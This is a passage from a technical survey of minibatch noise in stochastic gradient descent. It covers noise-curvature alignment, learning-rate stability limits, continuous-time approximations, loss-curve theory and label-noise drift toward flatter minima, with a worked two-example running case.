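For squared loss, the exponents are close to 1, as the decoupling approximation implies, although some fall slightly below the theoretical minimum. For cross-entropy, they are all above 1. With an exponent of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance.

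These fits cover only the largest eigenvalues, and the squared-loss networks had a softmax layer before the loss, which is not the usual regression setting. In a network with four hidden layers trained with cross-entropy, the exponent fell with each layer towards the output. When the layers were analysed together, the points did not necessarily lie on a single line.

The losses seem to differ because of how the size of each example's curvature relates to its direction. Under both losses, one eigenvalue dominated each example's Hessian. Under cross-entropy, examples with a larger top eigenvalue also had a top eigenvector closer to the sharp directions of the full Hessian. Replacing the top eigenvalues with their average lowered the cross-entropy exponent to about 1 but hardly changed the results for squared loss. So the exponent is 1 when the size of an example's curvature is unrelated to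 its direction, a condition that closely resembles the decoupling assumption.

The paper does not settle why this relation holds, but the form of the loss may explain part of it. In a two-class problem where the network gives the correct class probability q, the residual has size 1 − q and the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is q(1 − q). For a well-fitted example, q is close to 1, so the squared residual is roughly the square of the curvature. Directions that depend on poorly fitted examples therefore have more curvature and disproportionately more noise. Under squared loss, the curvature with respect to the output is 1 for every example, so this effect does not arise.

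### Theories that need only rough alignment

The decoupling approximation therefore does not reliably give every entry of Σ. It more reliably describes the size of the noise, which, for squared loss near a minimum, is largest in directions of high curvature and shrinks as the loss falls. The curvature limit of Wu and colleagues needs only a lower bound on μ, so it does not depend on the full formula. The escape rate of Mori and colleagues does depend on the formula, because their change of time variable works only if the noise covariance is the loss times a fixed matrix.

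Some recent theory still assumes that the noise variance in each direction is within constant factors of the curvature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, which studies an optimiser that moves each parameter by a fixed amount, using only the sign of its gradient. They justify the assumption for regression on Gaussian features.

Their result depends on this assumption. When noise dominates the gradient, the average sign of a parameter's gradient is proportional to the mean gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature λ, the error decays at a rate proportional to λ/√λ = √λ instead of λ, which narrows the gap between fast and slow patterns. This calculation requires each parameter to correspond to one eigenvector of the Hessian. With the exponent of 1.5 from the table,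 the rate would be proportional to λ^0.25, which would narrow the gap further.

Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated regression by making the noise covariance proportional to the Hessian raised to a power between 0 and 1, with the learning rates tuned separately. SignSGD beat SGD only when the power was close to 1. Their theory, fitted at batch sizes of 64 and 128, also predicted the loss of a language model with about 100 million parameters at a batch size of 256. That is weaker evidence for alignment, because the formula has seven adjustable constants and they did not measure the noise covariance in that experiment.

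## Minibatch noise in the outputs and the stability of training

The usual limit on the learning rate leaves out minibatch noise, and the curvature limit of Wu and colleagues leaves out the full-batch part of each step. Multiplying the SGD update by J keeps both parts and gives an equation for the n residuals instead of the p parameters.

### The mean and the second moment

For a linearised network with squared loss, one SGD step changes the residuals to

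r_new = r − (η/B) K P r,

where P is an n by n diagonal matrix whose i-th entry counts how often example i appears in the batch. Only P is random, and its average is (B/n) times the identity matrix, so

E[r_new] = (I − ηK/n) r.

The average residual therefore follows full-batch gradient descent exactly, whatever the batch size, and it shrinks to zero if η is below 2/λ_max(K/n). The average prediction at a new input also follows the full-batch prediction. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a related result for networks whose J changes. Their expected output, up to an error of order η, is the initial output plus a sum of kernel similarities to the training examples, taken along the training path and weighted by the loss derivatives.

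An average residual of zero does not imply a small loss, because large positive and negative residuals can cancel in the average. The loss depends on squares, so we need the second-moment matrix M = E[r rᵀ], whose trace divided by 2n is the expected loss. Using the noise covariance in output space, (η²/B)KCK, we get

M_new = (I − ηK/n) M (I − ηK/n) + (η²/B) K (diag(M)/n − M/n²) K,

where diag(M) is M with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. The first term is the full-batch step. The second exists only because of minibatches. Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, derive the equation for batches drawn without replacement, which multiplies the second term by (n − B)/(n − 1).

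The noise term is linear in M, so doubling the squared residuals doubles the noise. A linearised network that can fit all its targets therefore has no fixed noise floor, and its expected loss either decays to zero or grows without bound, depending on η and B. The noise term also couples the errors along different eigenvectors of K. Under full-batch training, the error along each eigenvector evolves independently, but diag(M) contains the squared residuals of individual examples, so error along one eigenvector produces noise along the others.

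### Two limits in the running example

With a batch of one, the running example has two possible steps.

| Example drawn | New residual at x = 1 | New residual at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | (1 − 3η) r_1 | r_2 − η r_1 |
| x = 0 | r_1 − η r_2 | (1 − η) r_2 |

If η is above 2/3, a gradient step on x = 1 alone flips the sign of the residual at x = 1 and increases its magnitude. Full-batch training avoids this because it averages the two examples, and the largest curvature of the average loss is 1.71, compared with 3 for the loss on x = 1 alone.

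To find the exact limit, we look for the learning rate at which some M stays the same from step to step. With B = 1, setting M_new = M and multiplying by K⁻¹ on both sides gives

K⁻¹M + MK⁻¹ = η diag(M).

Let m_1 and m_2 be the diagonal entries of M and m_12 the off-diagonal entry. The matrix equation is then three equations:

m_1 − m_12 = η m_1

3m_2 − m_12 = η m_2

4m_12 = m_1 + m_2.

Eliminating the three unknowns leaves 1/(1 − η) + 1/(3 − η) = 4, or 2η² − 7η + 4 = 0. The smaller root is (7 − √17)/4, about 0.72. The average residual is stable up to η = 1.17, so between 0.72 and 1.17 it converges while the expected loss diverges. At η = 0.8, for example, the slower pattern of the average residual shrinks by 23% per step, but the expected squared error eventually grows by 28% per step.

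The limit on the learning rate is lower for the true network, because its curvature rises as it fits the targets. At its flattest exact fit, K = [[5, 1], [1, 1]], and the same calculation gives a limit of 0.41 for a batch of one, compared with 0.76 for full-batch training. With η = 0.5, SGD on the linearised network converges, but the true network has no exact fit that is stable in this sense.

### Continuous time

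The limit of small learning rates replaces the random steps with a stochastic differential equation, a differential equation with a continuous random forcing term. Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, derive it for the outputs of a linearised network. For squared loss, in the notation used here and with t counted in steps, it is

dr = −(η/n) K r dt + (η/√B) J Σ^(1/2) dW.

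The first term is gradient flow. In the second, W is a Brownian motion with p independent components, and Σ depends on the current residuals. The derivation assumes sampling with replacement.

Replacing minibatch noise with Gaussian noise does not affect the expected loss of a linearised network, because M depends only on the mean and covariance of the noise. The error comes from the size of the steps. The continuous equation gives

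dM/dt = −(η/n)(KM + MK) + (η²/B) K (diag(M)/n − M/n²) K,

which omits the term η²KMK/n² from the discrete equation. For pattern k, the omitted term is a fraction ηλ_k/(2n) of the decay that remains. In the running example with η = 0.1, this fraction is 8.5% for the fast pattern and 1.5% for the slow one, so continuous time is a reasonable model. It is a bad model near the limit of stability. With a batch of one, the expected loss in continuous time stays stable up to η = 1.61, more than twice the true limit of 0.72 and above even the full-batch limit. Larger batches do not reduce this error, because the omitted term does not depend on B.

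### Predicting fine-tuning time

Zancato and colleagues used the equation to predict how many steps fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet would take. They computed K at the pretrained weights with projected gradients and solved the equation numerically on the training outputs. For the noise, they kept only the diagonal of Σ, measured it once at the start, and scaled it down as the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs shrank. They handled momentum β by replacing η with η/(1 − β).

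Each task had five random classes from an image dataset, with up to 150 images per class, and training was limited to 150 steps. Training time was defined as the first step at which the loss came within a chosen margin of its final value. For a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy, the predicted time was within 13% of the true time in 95% of cases for gradient descent and within 20% for SGD. Prediction took 30 to 45 times less computing time than training.

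This is good evidence that a linearised network can track the outputs in short fine-tuning runs, but the measure compares each curve with its own endpoint, so a predicted curve that levels off at the wrong loss can still give the right time. Zancato and colleagues saw such curves under cross-entropy. The predictions were also less accurate for the slow final phase. At the higher learning rate, the predicted time to come within 1% of the final loss was off by 6 to 21 steps, depending on the dataset, while the predicted time to come within 40% was off by at most 7.

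They also tested the theory with the noise held constant instead of shrinking with the loss. The predicted error then levelled off above zero, whereas the error in real SGD training went to zero. The linearised network predicted the outputs much better than the weights, which could follow a substantially different path from the real network's weights.

*Stochastic Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also projects a stochastic differential equation for SGD into function space, with noise weighted by the residuals, and derives a kernel that includes this noise. According to the paper, this kernel represents SGD better than the ordinary NTK does and explains why minibatch noise leads to flatter minima. Its experiments use only two moons, a toy dataset of points in two interleaved half-circles in the plane, so they don't show whether the kernel is accurate, or even computable, for networks of practical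 size.

### The noise kernel norm

Solving the exact equation for M requires tracking about n²/2 numbers, which is too many for a large dataset. The noise kernel norm of Agarwala and Pennington summarises stability in one number, which is 0 for full-batch training and 1 at the threshold where noise makes training unstable.

We can derive its simplest form by following the error that the noise adds. Let μ_k = λ_k/n be the eigenvalues of K/n, and let S be the expected squared length of the residual. If each eigenvector of K is spread evenly over many examples, the noise in one step adds about (η²μ_k²/B)S to the squared error along pattern k. This added error then shrinks by a factor of (1 − ημ_k)² per step. Summed over all later steps, it amounts to

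(η²μ_k²/B)S / (1 − (1 − ημ_k)²) = ημ_k S/(B(2 − ημ_k)).

Adding up the patterns and dividing by S gives

norm ≈ (η/B) Σ μ_k/(2 − ημ_k).

The norm is therefore the total new squared error that results from the noise caused by each unit of squared error, like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is below 1, the error dies out. Agarwala and Pennington take this formula from Courtney Paquette and colleagues (2021), who studied SGD on regression problems with many examples, many parameters and eigenvectors that point in random directions.

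If η is far below the full-batch limit, every ημ_k is much smaller than 2 and the formula simplifies to

norm ≈ (η/(2B)) tr(K/n).

The trace is much cheaper to compute than the eigenvalues.

The whole spectrum matters because every pattern adds new error. Suppose K/n has one eigenvalue of 10 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01. The full-batch limit on the learning rate depends only on the largest eigenvalue, so it is 0.2. Solving for the learning rate at which the norm reaches 1 gives the following limits.

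| Batch size | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.198 |
| Full batch | 0.2 |

With a batch size of one, the small eigenvalues contribute about 90% of the norm, although each is a thousandth of the largest. Noise sets the limit when the batch size is below roughly the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 11 here.

The general definition tracks the expected squared error along each pattern and ignores correlations between patterns, without assuming that the eigenvectors are spread evenly. Each training step multiplies these squared errors by a matrix D + N, where D is diagonal and describes the decay of each pattern, and N describes the noise. The norm is the largest eigenvalue of (I − D)⁻¹N. Agarwala and Pennington prove that, under this approximation, the expected loss goes to zero exactly when the norm and all the entries of D are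 below 1.

In the running example with B = 1, the definition gives a norm of 1.31η, so the predicted limit is 0.76, close to the true 0.72. The trace formula gives η/2 × 2 = η, for a limit of 1.0. This limit is too high because the formula is meant for many examples with evenly spread eigenvectors, whereas 85% of the squared length of the fast eigenvector lies on x = 1, the example with the longer gradient. The sum over eigenvalues gives a limit of 0.56, which is too low because its derivation drops the M/n² term, which is not small when n = 2.

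Agarwala and Pennington simulated regression problems with 100 outputs, 120 parameters and a batch size of 5. The norm predicted divergence accurately for a random J. It also did so when the eigenvalues were very uneven, although the two simpler formulas became less accurate in that case. But when they added random numbers to the diagonal of K, which concentrated the eigenvectors on single examples, training diverged with a norm well below 1. A low norm is therefore weak evidence of stability if a few examples have much longer gradients than the rest.

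### The exact threshold

Mulayoff and Michaeli derive the limit without any approximation of the noise, for the parameters near a minimum instead of the outputs. Let H be the Hessian at an exact fit, H_i the Hessian of example i's loss (which is g_ig_iᵀ for squared loss), and S the second-moment matrix of the parameters' displacement from the fit. At the largest stable learning rate, some nonzero S stays the same from step to step:

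HS + SH = η [(1 − w) HSH + w · (average of H_iSH_i)], with w = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)).

Their closed-form solution is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from H and the H_i. This matrix has p² rows, so it is usually too large to compute.

SGD has the same limit as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability w and a full-batch step otherwise. For batch size B, the weight w is exactly 1/B when sampling with replacement, and about 1/B without replacement if the batch is much smaller than the dataset. Reducing the batch size never raises the limit. The running example, sampled with replacement, shows how quickly the limit approaches the full-batch value as B grows.

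| Batch size | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 1.15 |
| Full batch | 1.17 |

A simpler upper bound on the limit depends only on the top eigenvector of H and the curvature of each example's loss along it. The bound is lower when this curvature varies more between examples. In the example with B = 1, the two curvatures are 2.91 and 0.5, and the bound is 0.78.

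Mulayoff and Michaeli tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer, trained on some of the MNIST handwritten digits. They started from large weights, where the curvature is high, and gradually raised the learning rate η, so that SGD had to move until it reached a minimum that was just stable. For batches of 32 or more, the largest final curvature was almost exactly 2/η, as in full-batch training. For small batches it was well below 2/η. With batches of one and two, a lower bound on the quantity in their formula came close to 2/η, which confirms the threshold where noise matters most.

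These limits apply to the expected squared error, which a few extreme runs can dominate, so typical runs might converge at somewhat higher learning rates. Mulayoff and Michaeli discuss a theory of convergence in probability in which SGD can converge at learning rates far above the full-batch limit, but they note that this did not happen in two extensive experimental studies.

### The edge of stability with and without noise

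In a real network K changes, so the limit moves during training. With full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to increase early in training until it reaches 2/η. A linearised network would diverge beyond that point. In a real network, the parameters start to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, and the oscillation moves them to a region of lower curvature. The curvature then hovers around 2/η while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

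Agarwala and Pennington asked whether the noise kernel norm behaves similarly under SGD. They trained a fully connected network with squared loss on 2,500 MNIST digits, a dataset small enough for them to compute the norm exactly. With a batch size of one, the outcome depended on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Noise kernel norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Well below 1 | Fell smoothly but slowly |
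| Intermediate | Rose above 1, then settled just below it | Fell quickly |
| High | Stayed above 1 for a long time | Fell slowly |
| Highest | – | Diverged |

Over a wide range of intermediate learning rates, the norm ended between 0.7 and 0.9 after 480 epochs. A linearised network would diverge when the norm is too high, so something in the nonlinear training must reduce it. The return below 1 happened once, over many steps, unlike the rapid oscillation of full-batch training.

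The largest eigenvalue was much less informative at small batch sizes. It did not reach 2/η, and it predicted the final loss poorly. At a fixed number of epochs, the lowest final losses came with a final norm between about 0.6 and 0.8. Training with the norm close to 1 is inefficient because the noise keeps adding error to every pattern, so they all converge more slowly. By contrast, at the full-batch edge of stability, only the pattern with the largest eigenvalue converges slowly.

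The evidence for larger networks is less direct. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, K has 500,000 rows, so Agarwala and Pennington estimated its norm with the trace formula, replacing η with η/(1 − β) to account for momentum β = 0.9. The estimate rose sharply early in training, levelled off, and fell at the end, mainly because the schedule lowered the learning rate. It stayed of order 1 across base learning rates spanning a factor of 100. The runs with the lowest test errors had a median norm between 0.4 and 0.8, and an MLP-Mixer gave similar results. For a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy, a version of the formula for other losses captured only some aspects of training. The derivation expands the loss around a minimum, and such networks may be far from one for most of training.

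By the trace formula, the common rule of thumb of increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size keeps the norm fixed, because η/B stays the same. In the MNIST experiments, runs with the same η/B behaved similarly at small batch sizes. At larger batch sizes, training under this rule diverged because the full-batch limit on η does not rise with B.

### Slower growth of curvature at small batch sizes

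SGD with small batches usually ends with a lower top eigenvalue than full-batch training at the same learning rate, partly because sharp minima are unstable under noise. The curvature also grows more slowly from early in training, which Agarwala and Pennington call conservative sharpening.

The analysis uses the quadratic model, which holds the second derivatives H_i fixed instead of J. It averages over the choice of batch and over initial residuals and H_i drawn at random and independently of J. Minibatch noise has two opposite effects on an eigenvalue of K. In the first step, it increases the eigenvalue by an amount proportional to η² tr(K/n)/B, because random parameter movement adds to the squared length of J's rows on average. Over the next steps, it reduces the rate of growth by an amount proportional to the cube of the corresponding singular value of J. Small batches therefore make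 the largest eigenvalue rise faster at first but level off sooner. The slowdown is strongest for large eigenvalues, and stronger still if the second derivatives are concentrated in the same patterns, as earlier work had found for real networks.

This would explain why small-batch training can reach the noise limit without reaching the full-batch limit. The top eigenvalue stays below 2/η, while the many smaller eigenvalues keep growing and increase the trace. But the calculation covers only the first steps from a random start and leaves out the alignment between residuals and J, which causes much of the growth in real training.

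### Loss curves for fixed features

Stability tells us whether the expected loss goes to zero, but not how fast. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, calculate the whole expected loss curve for a model that is linear in its parameters, such as a linearised network. In their basic setting, every batch contains new examples with Gaussian features, and the model can represent the target exactly. Let μ_k now be the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, which is G for an unlimited dataset, and let c_k be the expected squared error of the parameters along the k-th eigenvector. Then the expected squared error on new data is Σ μ_k c_k, and each step changes c_k to

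[(1 − ημ_k)² + η²μ_k²/B] c_k + (η²μ_k/B) Σ_j μ_j c_j.

The last term couples the patterns because the noise from the total error adds to each of them. When Bordelon and Pehlevan left out the coupling, they could no longer predict the best batch size.

In the simplest case, all N features have an eigenvalue of 1. The best learning rate is then B/(N + B + 1), and each step removes a fraction B/(N + B + 1) of the expected loss. With 1,000 features and a batch of one, that is about 0.1% per step, whereas full-batch training on unlimited data could fit the target in a single step with η = 1. For a fixed total number of gradient evaluations, however, a batch of one is optimal in this case.

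Real features have very uneven eigenvalues. If μ_k falls as k^(−b) and the initial loss along pattern k falls as k^(−a), the loss decreases with the number of steps t as t^(−(a−1)/b), provided the noise is small. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimated these exponents from the infinite-width NTK for fully connected networks of different depths on MNIST. The predicted rates matched those of the test loss in real networks of width 500. Deeper networks trained faster because their eigenvalues fell more slowly with k. For random features, the best batch size at a fixed number of gradient evaluations was again small, though above one at larger learning rates.

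A fixed training set changes the equations, because the Gaussian assumption no longer holds exactly. Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky (2022), in *A View of Mini-Batch SGD via Generating Functions*, show that the eigenvalues of K and the initial error along each eigenvector do not then determine the loss curve. Two problems can share all of these numbers and have very different noise, depending on how the eigenvectors are distributed over the examples. To get a solvable theory, they approximate the noise covariance as

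Σ ≈ 2L G − τ∇L∇Lᵀ,

where τ is a constant. This is the decoupling approximation plus a multiple of the mean-gradient term. If the residuals are unrelated to the gradient vectors, τ is 1. For Gaussian features τ is −1, which recovers the exact result of Wu and colleagues.

For a large dataset and no momentum, their stability condition is

(η/B) Σ μ_k/(2 − ημ_k + τημ_k/B) < 1,

which differs from the high-dimensional formula for the noise kernel norm only by the last term in the denominator. With B = 1 and τ = 1, the terms in ημ_k cancel and the condition becomes η tr(K/n)/2 < 1. So the limit of 1.0 that the trace formula gives in the running example is exactly what the decoupling approximation implies. The true limit is lower because large residuals tend to occur on the example with the longer gradient.

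The theory of Velikanov and colleagues also covers momentum. In full-batch training, gradually raising β towards 1 at a fixed learning rate can speed up convergence. With minibatches, this eventually makes training diverge, because training is stable only while the effective learning rate η/(1 − β) stays below a limit that depends on the spectrum and is roughly proportional to B. If there are infinitely many eigenvalues and they fall as k^(−ν) with ν at most 1, the trace is infinite and SGD eventually diverges at any constant learning rate. At a small learning rate, the divergence can take a very long time to appear, and until then the loss looks like that of full-batch training.

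When ν is above 1 and training is stable, the effect of noise depends on how fast the full-batch loss would fall. If it would fall more slowly than t^(−(2 − 1/ν)), the SGD loss falls at the same power of t, and noise changes only the constant factor. Higher momentum helps in this case. If the full-batch loss would fall faster, noise eventually limits the SGD loss to the rate t^(−(2 − 1/ν)). Higher momentum can then hurt, and even a negative β is sometimes best. The paper's MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems belong to the first case. On MNIST, the training loss fell roughly as t^(−0.25), and the loss curve from the approximation with τ = 1 agreed well with the real network's at batch sizes of 10 and 100.

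## Noise that remains at the end of training

Even when training is stable, the parameters may not converge. If a linearised network can fit every target, the gradient noise shrinks to zero with the residuals and SGD converges to an exact fit. If the targets contradict each other, or if we add new random errors to them at every step, some noise always remains and the parameters keep fluctuating. If the targets contain fixed errors and the network has enough parameters to fit them, SGD still converges, but to parameters that depend on the errors.

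In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out that adding δ or −δ at random to a target each time it is used is equivalent to running plain SGD on a dataset with two copies of every example, one with the target raised by δ and one with it lowered by δ. The two targets contradict each other, so no network can fit both copies.

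### The size of the fluctuations

Suppose that a linearised network can fit its targets, and that each time SGD draws an example we add a new random error with variance s² to its target. Close to the exact fit, the gradient noise of a batch has covariance s²G/B. Let δ now be the displacement from the fit. One step changes it to (I − ηG)δ plus independent noise, so the covariance of δ, which we call C in this section, changes to

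C_new = (I − ηG) C (I − ηG) + η²s²G/B.

The fluctuations are stationary when C_new = C. For small η we can drop the term η²GCG, which leaves

GC + CG = (η/B) s² G.

The solution is

C = (ηs²/(2B)) Π,

where Π is the projection onto the row space of J. The parameters do not fluctuate along directions that leave all the training outputs unchanged, and they fluctuate equally in all the others. The noise is stronger along directions of high curvature, but the gradient also pulls the parameters back faster there, and the two effects cancel exactly. Fluctuations along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ take about 1/(ημ) steps to build up, so the flattest directions reach their full variance last.

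The variance of the output on training example i is g_iᵀCg_i = ηs²K_ii/(2B). Its average over the training set is

(ηs²/(2B)) tr G.

In the running example tr G = 2, so the average is ηs²/B, with 1.5ηs²/B at x = 1 and 0.5ηs²/B at x = 0. Apart from the factor s², this is the trace formula for the noise kernel norm.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) shows that if we keep the term η²GCG, the variance along an eigenvector of G becomes ηs²/(B(2 − ημ)). Summing over the eigenvectors gives s² times the eigenvalue formula for the norm. This still leaves out a feedback effect. The fluctuations make the residuals nonzero, which causes ordinary minibatch noise and adds to the fluctuations. The table gives the average output variance in the linearised running example with a batch of one, in units of s². For the last column, we solved the exact equation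 for the second moments of the residuals.

| Learning rate | Small-η formula | Keeping η²GCG | With feedback (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 22.75 |

The exact variance goes to infinity at η = 0.72, the same stability limit as without label noise.

### Errors that do not change

Now suppose that the target errors are fixed. If the rows of J are linearly independent, training ends with the model fitting the wrong targets exactly. The final parameters differ from those that training on the correct targets would give by JᵀK⁻¹ε, where ε is the vector of errors. Over random draws of ε, this displacement has variance s²/λ_k along the right singular vector v_k, where λ_k is the squared singular value. The variance does not depend on the learning rate or batch size, and it is largest in the directions that the training data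 constrain least.

| Variance in the linearised example | Correct targets | Fresh errors, small η | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, fast direction | 0 | 0.5ηs²/B | 0.29s² |
| Parameters, slow direction | 0 | 0.5ηs²/B | 1.71s² |
| Output at x = 1 | 0 | 1.5ηs²/B | s² |
| Output at x = 2 | 0 | 4.5ηs²/B | 5s² |

With η = 0.1 and a batch of one, fixed errors cause about 11 times as much variance at the new input x = 2 as fresh errors of the same size, because fresh errors mostly average out over many steps.

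If there are too many examples to fit, fixed errors in the targets shift the solution and keep it fluctuating. In the linear regression simulations with noisy targets in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, the weights fluctuated at the end of training only when there were fewer weights than examples.

### Test prediction variance

Arpit treats fluctuations and displacements together. His test prediction variance is the average squared change in a trained network's output at new inputs when its parameters move by a small random amount. To first order it equals

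Tr(H_eff C),

where C is the covariance of the parameter movement and H_eff is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over inputs x, with J(x) the Jacobian at x alone. On the training inputs, H_eff is G. The matrix H_eff does not depend on the targets, and C depends on what moves the parameters, which could be SGD, label errors or rounding the weights to fewer bits.

For fixed label errors, the formula becomes

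s² Σ b_k/λ_k,

where b_k is the average squared component of the output gradient g(x) along v_k at the test inputs. At x = 2 in the example, the two terms are 2.15 and 2.85, which add up to the 5 in the table. Small singular values of J increase the variance only if the test gradients have components along the same directions. Arpit argues that this is why extra parameters protect against label errors, since the small singular values of very wide networks stay away from zero.

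He tested the formula on three-layer ReLU networks with widths from 128 to 1,600, trained on 1,000 examples. With target errors of standard deviation 0.01, the predicted and measured variances both fell as the width increased, and so did the test loss. With errors ten times as large, the variance at test inputs still followed the formula, but the variance at training inputs rose towards s². If a network fits the errors exactly, each training output moves by exactly the error in its target, so the training variance is s² for every such network and can't be used to distinguish them.

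The formula is hard to evaluate for larger networks because of the small singular values. Arpit tried to solve the equations iteratively for a MobileNet on CIFAR-10, but the method did not converge even on 2,000 to 4,000 examples. He instead added noise to the trained network's own outputs, retrained the network briefly on these noisy outputs, and measured how much its predictions changed.

In practice we would like to estimate the variance from training inputs alone. Arpit compared the variance at training and test inputs in 324 configurations that differed in the synthetic task, the input dimension, the network's size and the source of noise (label errors or SGD). The variances covered more than five orders of magnitude. With 1,000 training examples, the training and test variances agreed closely, even for networks of width one and networks that generalised badly. With ten examples, they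 often differed greatly. He discarded runs in which the first-order approximation was inaccurate, so the results cover only small parameter movements.

His theorem guarantees agreement in the limit of large width and many examples. It assumes that the training and test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, that K stays near its initial value, and that C is a multiple of the identity on all p parameters. The last assumption doesn't hold for label errors. Fresh errors move the parameters equally in all directions only within the row space of J, and fixed errors move them mostly along its weakest directions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain most of the agreement in the experiments.

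Arpit also trained one network with seven strengths of weight decay and measured how sensitive each version was to label errors. The training-set variance identified the most robust version, whereas the trace of H_eff, a common measure of sharpness, did not. A possible reason is that large singular values dominate the trace, while small ones can dominate the sum Σ b_k/λ_k in the variance formula.

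### Drift along the exact fits

If J is fixed, the fluctuations have no preferred direction and the average position of the parameters never changes. In a real network J depends on the parameters, and the fluctuations cause a slow drift. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) notes that the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension p − n when K is invertible at every exact fit. In the running example this surface is the curve ab = 2, c = 1.

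To derive the drift, let ξ be a small displacement from an exact fit. To second order, the residual of example i is g_i·ξ + ξᵀH_iξ/2, and to first order its output gradient is g_i + H_iξ. The loss gradient is the average over examples of the product of the two. The first-order part of this product averages to zero over the fluctuations. With C = (ηs²/(2B))Π, the second-order part averages to

(ηs²/(2B)) (H_i g_i + ½ Tr(H_iΠ) g_i).

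The term in g_i lies in the row space of J, where the slope of the loss balances it after a slight shift of the parameters. The other term, H_i g_i, is half the gradient of |g_i|². The average of |g_i|² over the examples is tr G, so SGD with label noise behaves on average like gradient descent on

L + (ηs²/(4B)) tr G.

On the surface of exact fits, L is zero, so the parameters drift towards a smaller trace of G, which equals the trace of the Hessian there.

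In the running example, we can check this without any approximation. Suppose that SGD draws x = 1 in a batch of one, and let e be the residual including the label error. The step changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea, so

a² − b² becomes (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²).

A step on x = 0 leaves a and b unchanged. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², but SGD shrinks it toward zero every time it draws x = 1 and e is not zero. Near an exact fit the average of e² is about s², so a² − b² shrinks by a fraction η²s²/2 per step on average, the rate that the penalty on tr G predicts. The drift ends near a = b = √2, the flattest exact fit. With correct targets, e is just the residual, so the drift stops once the residuals reach zero.

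With η = 0.1 and s = 0.5, a² − b² halves about every 550 steps. Starting from the exact fit a = 2, b = 1, the slower of the two error patterns halves about every 17 steps, so the fluctuations settle much faster than J changes. In the widened version of the example, each step on x = 1 multiplies w_i² − v_i² for each hidden unit by 1 − η²e²/m. This makes the drift m times slower, so the halving time at width 10,000 is about 5.5 million steps. Very wide networks trained with label noise can therefore stay lazy for a long time, but they eventually leave the lazy regime.

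### From a local result to a global one

Blanc and colleagues discovered this effect and proved it near a single exact fit. Their result covers about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the parameters move a distance of order η^0.4. This distance vanishes as η goes to zero, so the result does not show where the drift ends up. Damian and colleagues combined many such local arguments and proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the penalised loss in a polynomial number of steps. Li and colleagues took η to zero while the number of steps grew as 1/η², and proved that the parameters then follow a continuous path along the surface of exact fits. Their theorem also covers other kinds of noise.

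At larger learning rates, the penalty of Damian and colleagues replaces tr G/4 with

−(1/(2η)) tr log(I − ηG/2).

This penalises large eigenvalues more heavily than the trace formula does. The penalty is 39% larger for an eigenvalue of 1/η and about three times as large for 1.9/η. They also found that momentum β multiplies the strength of the penalty by 1/(1 − β), which is 10 for β = 0.9.

### What the drift selects

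In the running example, every exact fit computes the function 2x + 1, so the drift changes K but not the predictions. In larger models, it can change the predictions too. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) study the model f(x) = v_1²x_1 + … + v_d²x_d with fewer examples than weights. Its output gradient has entries 2v_jx_j, so for inputs of unit variance tr G is about 4(v_1² + … + v_d²). The drift therefore penalises the sum of the model's effective weights, v_j². As in lasso regression, this penalty favours solutions with few nonzero weights.

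HaoChen and colleagues prove that SGD with label noise recovers a target that uses only a few of the inputs, even from an arbitrarily large starting point. From the same starting point, gradient descent without noise stays in the lazy regime and overfits with a dense solution. The theorem requires very strong label noise, of order τ²d² or more, where τ is the size of the initial weights, and a schedule of three learning rates.

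Li and colleagues remove the schedule and allow negative weights. If the learning rate is small enough, training with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ log d to learn a target with κ nonzero weights out of d. For the linearised model trained on n examples, they prove that the expected test error is at least 1 − n/d times the error of always predicting zero. With 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples, that is at least 90%, however few of the weights are nonzero.

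The drift vanishes if every H_i is zero, because J is then constant. This agrees with experiments by Blanc and colleagues on ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs. When they trained both layers with label noise, networks with ten different starting points learned simple interpolations of 12 data points. Without label noise, the final function depended strongly on the starting point. Label noise had no such effect when they trained only one layer.

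The evidence from larger networks is encouraging but less specific. Damian and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to solutions that fit the training set but generalised badly, then continued training while flipping labels at random 20% of the time. The network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD when it started from a solution with 76% test accuracy. It came within 1% of that baseline when it started from a solution with 48%, which they had produced by making the network memorise random labels. The trace of the Hessian and the test accuracy were strongly correlated during these runs, but the experiment does not show that the lower trace caused the better accuracy.

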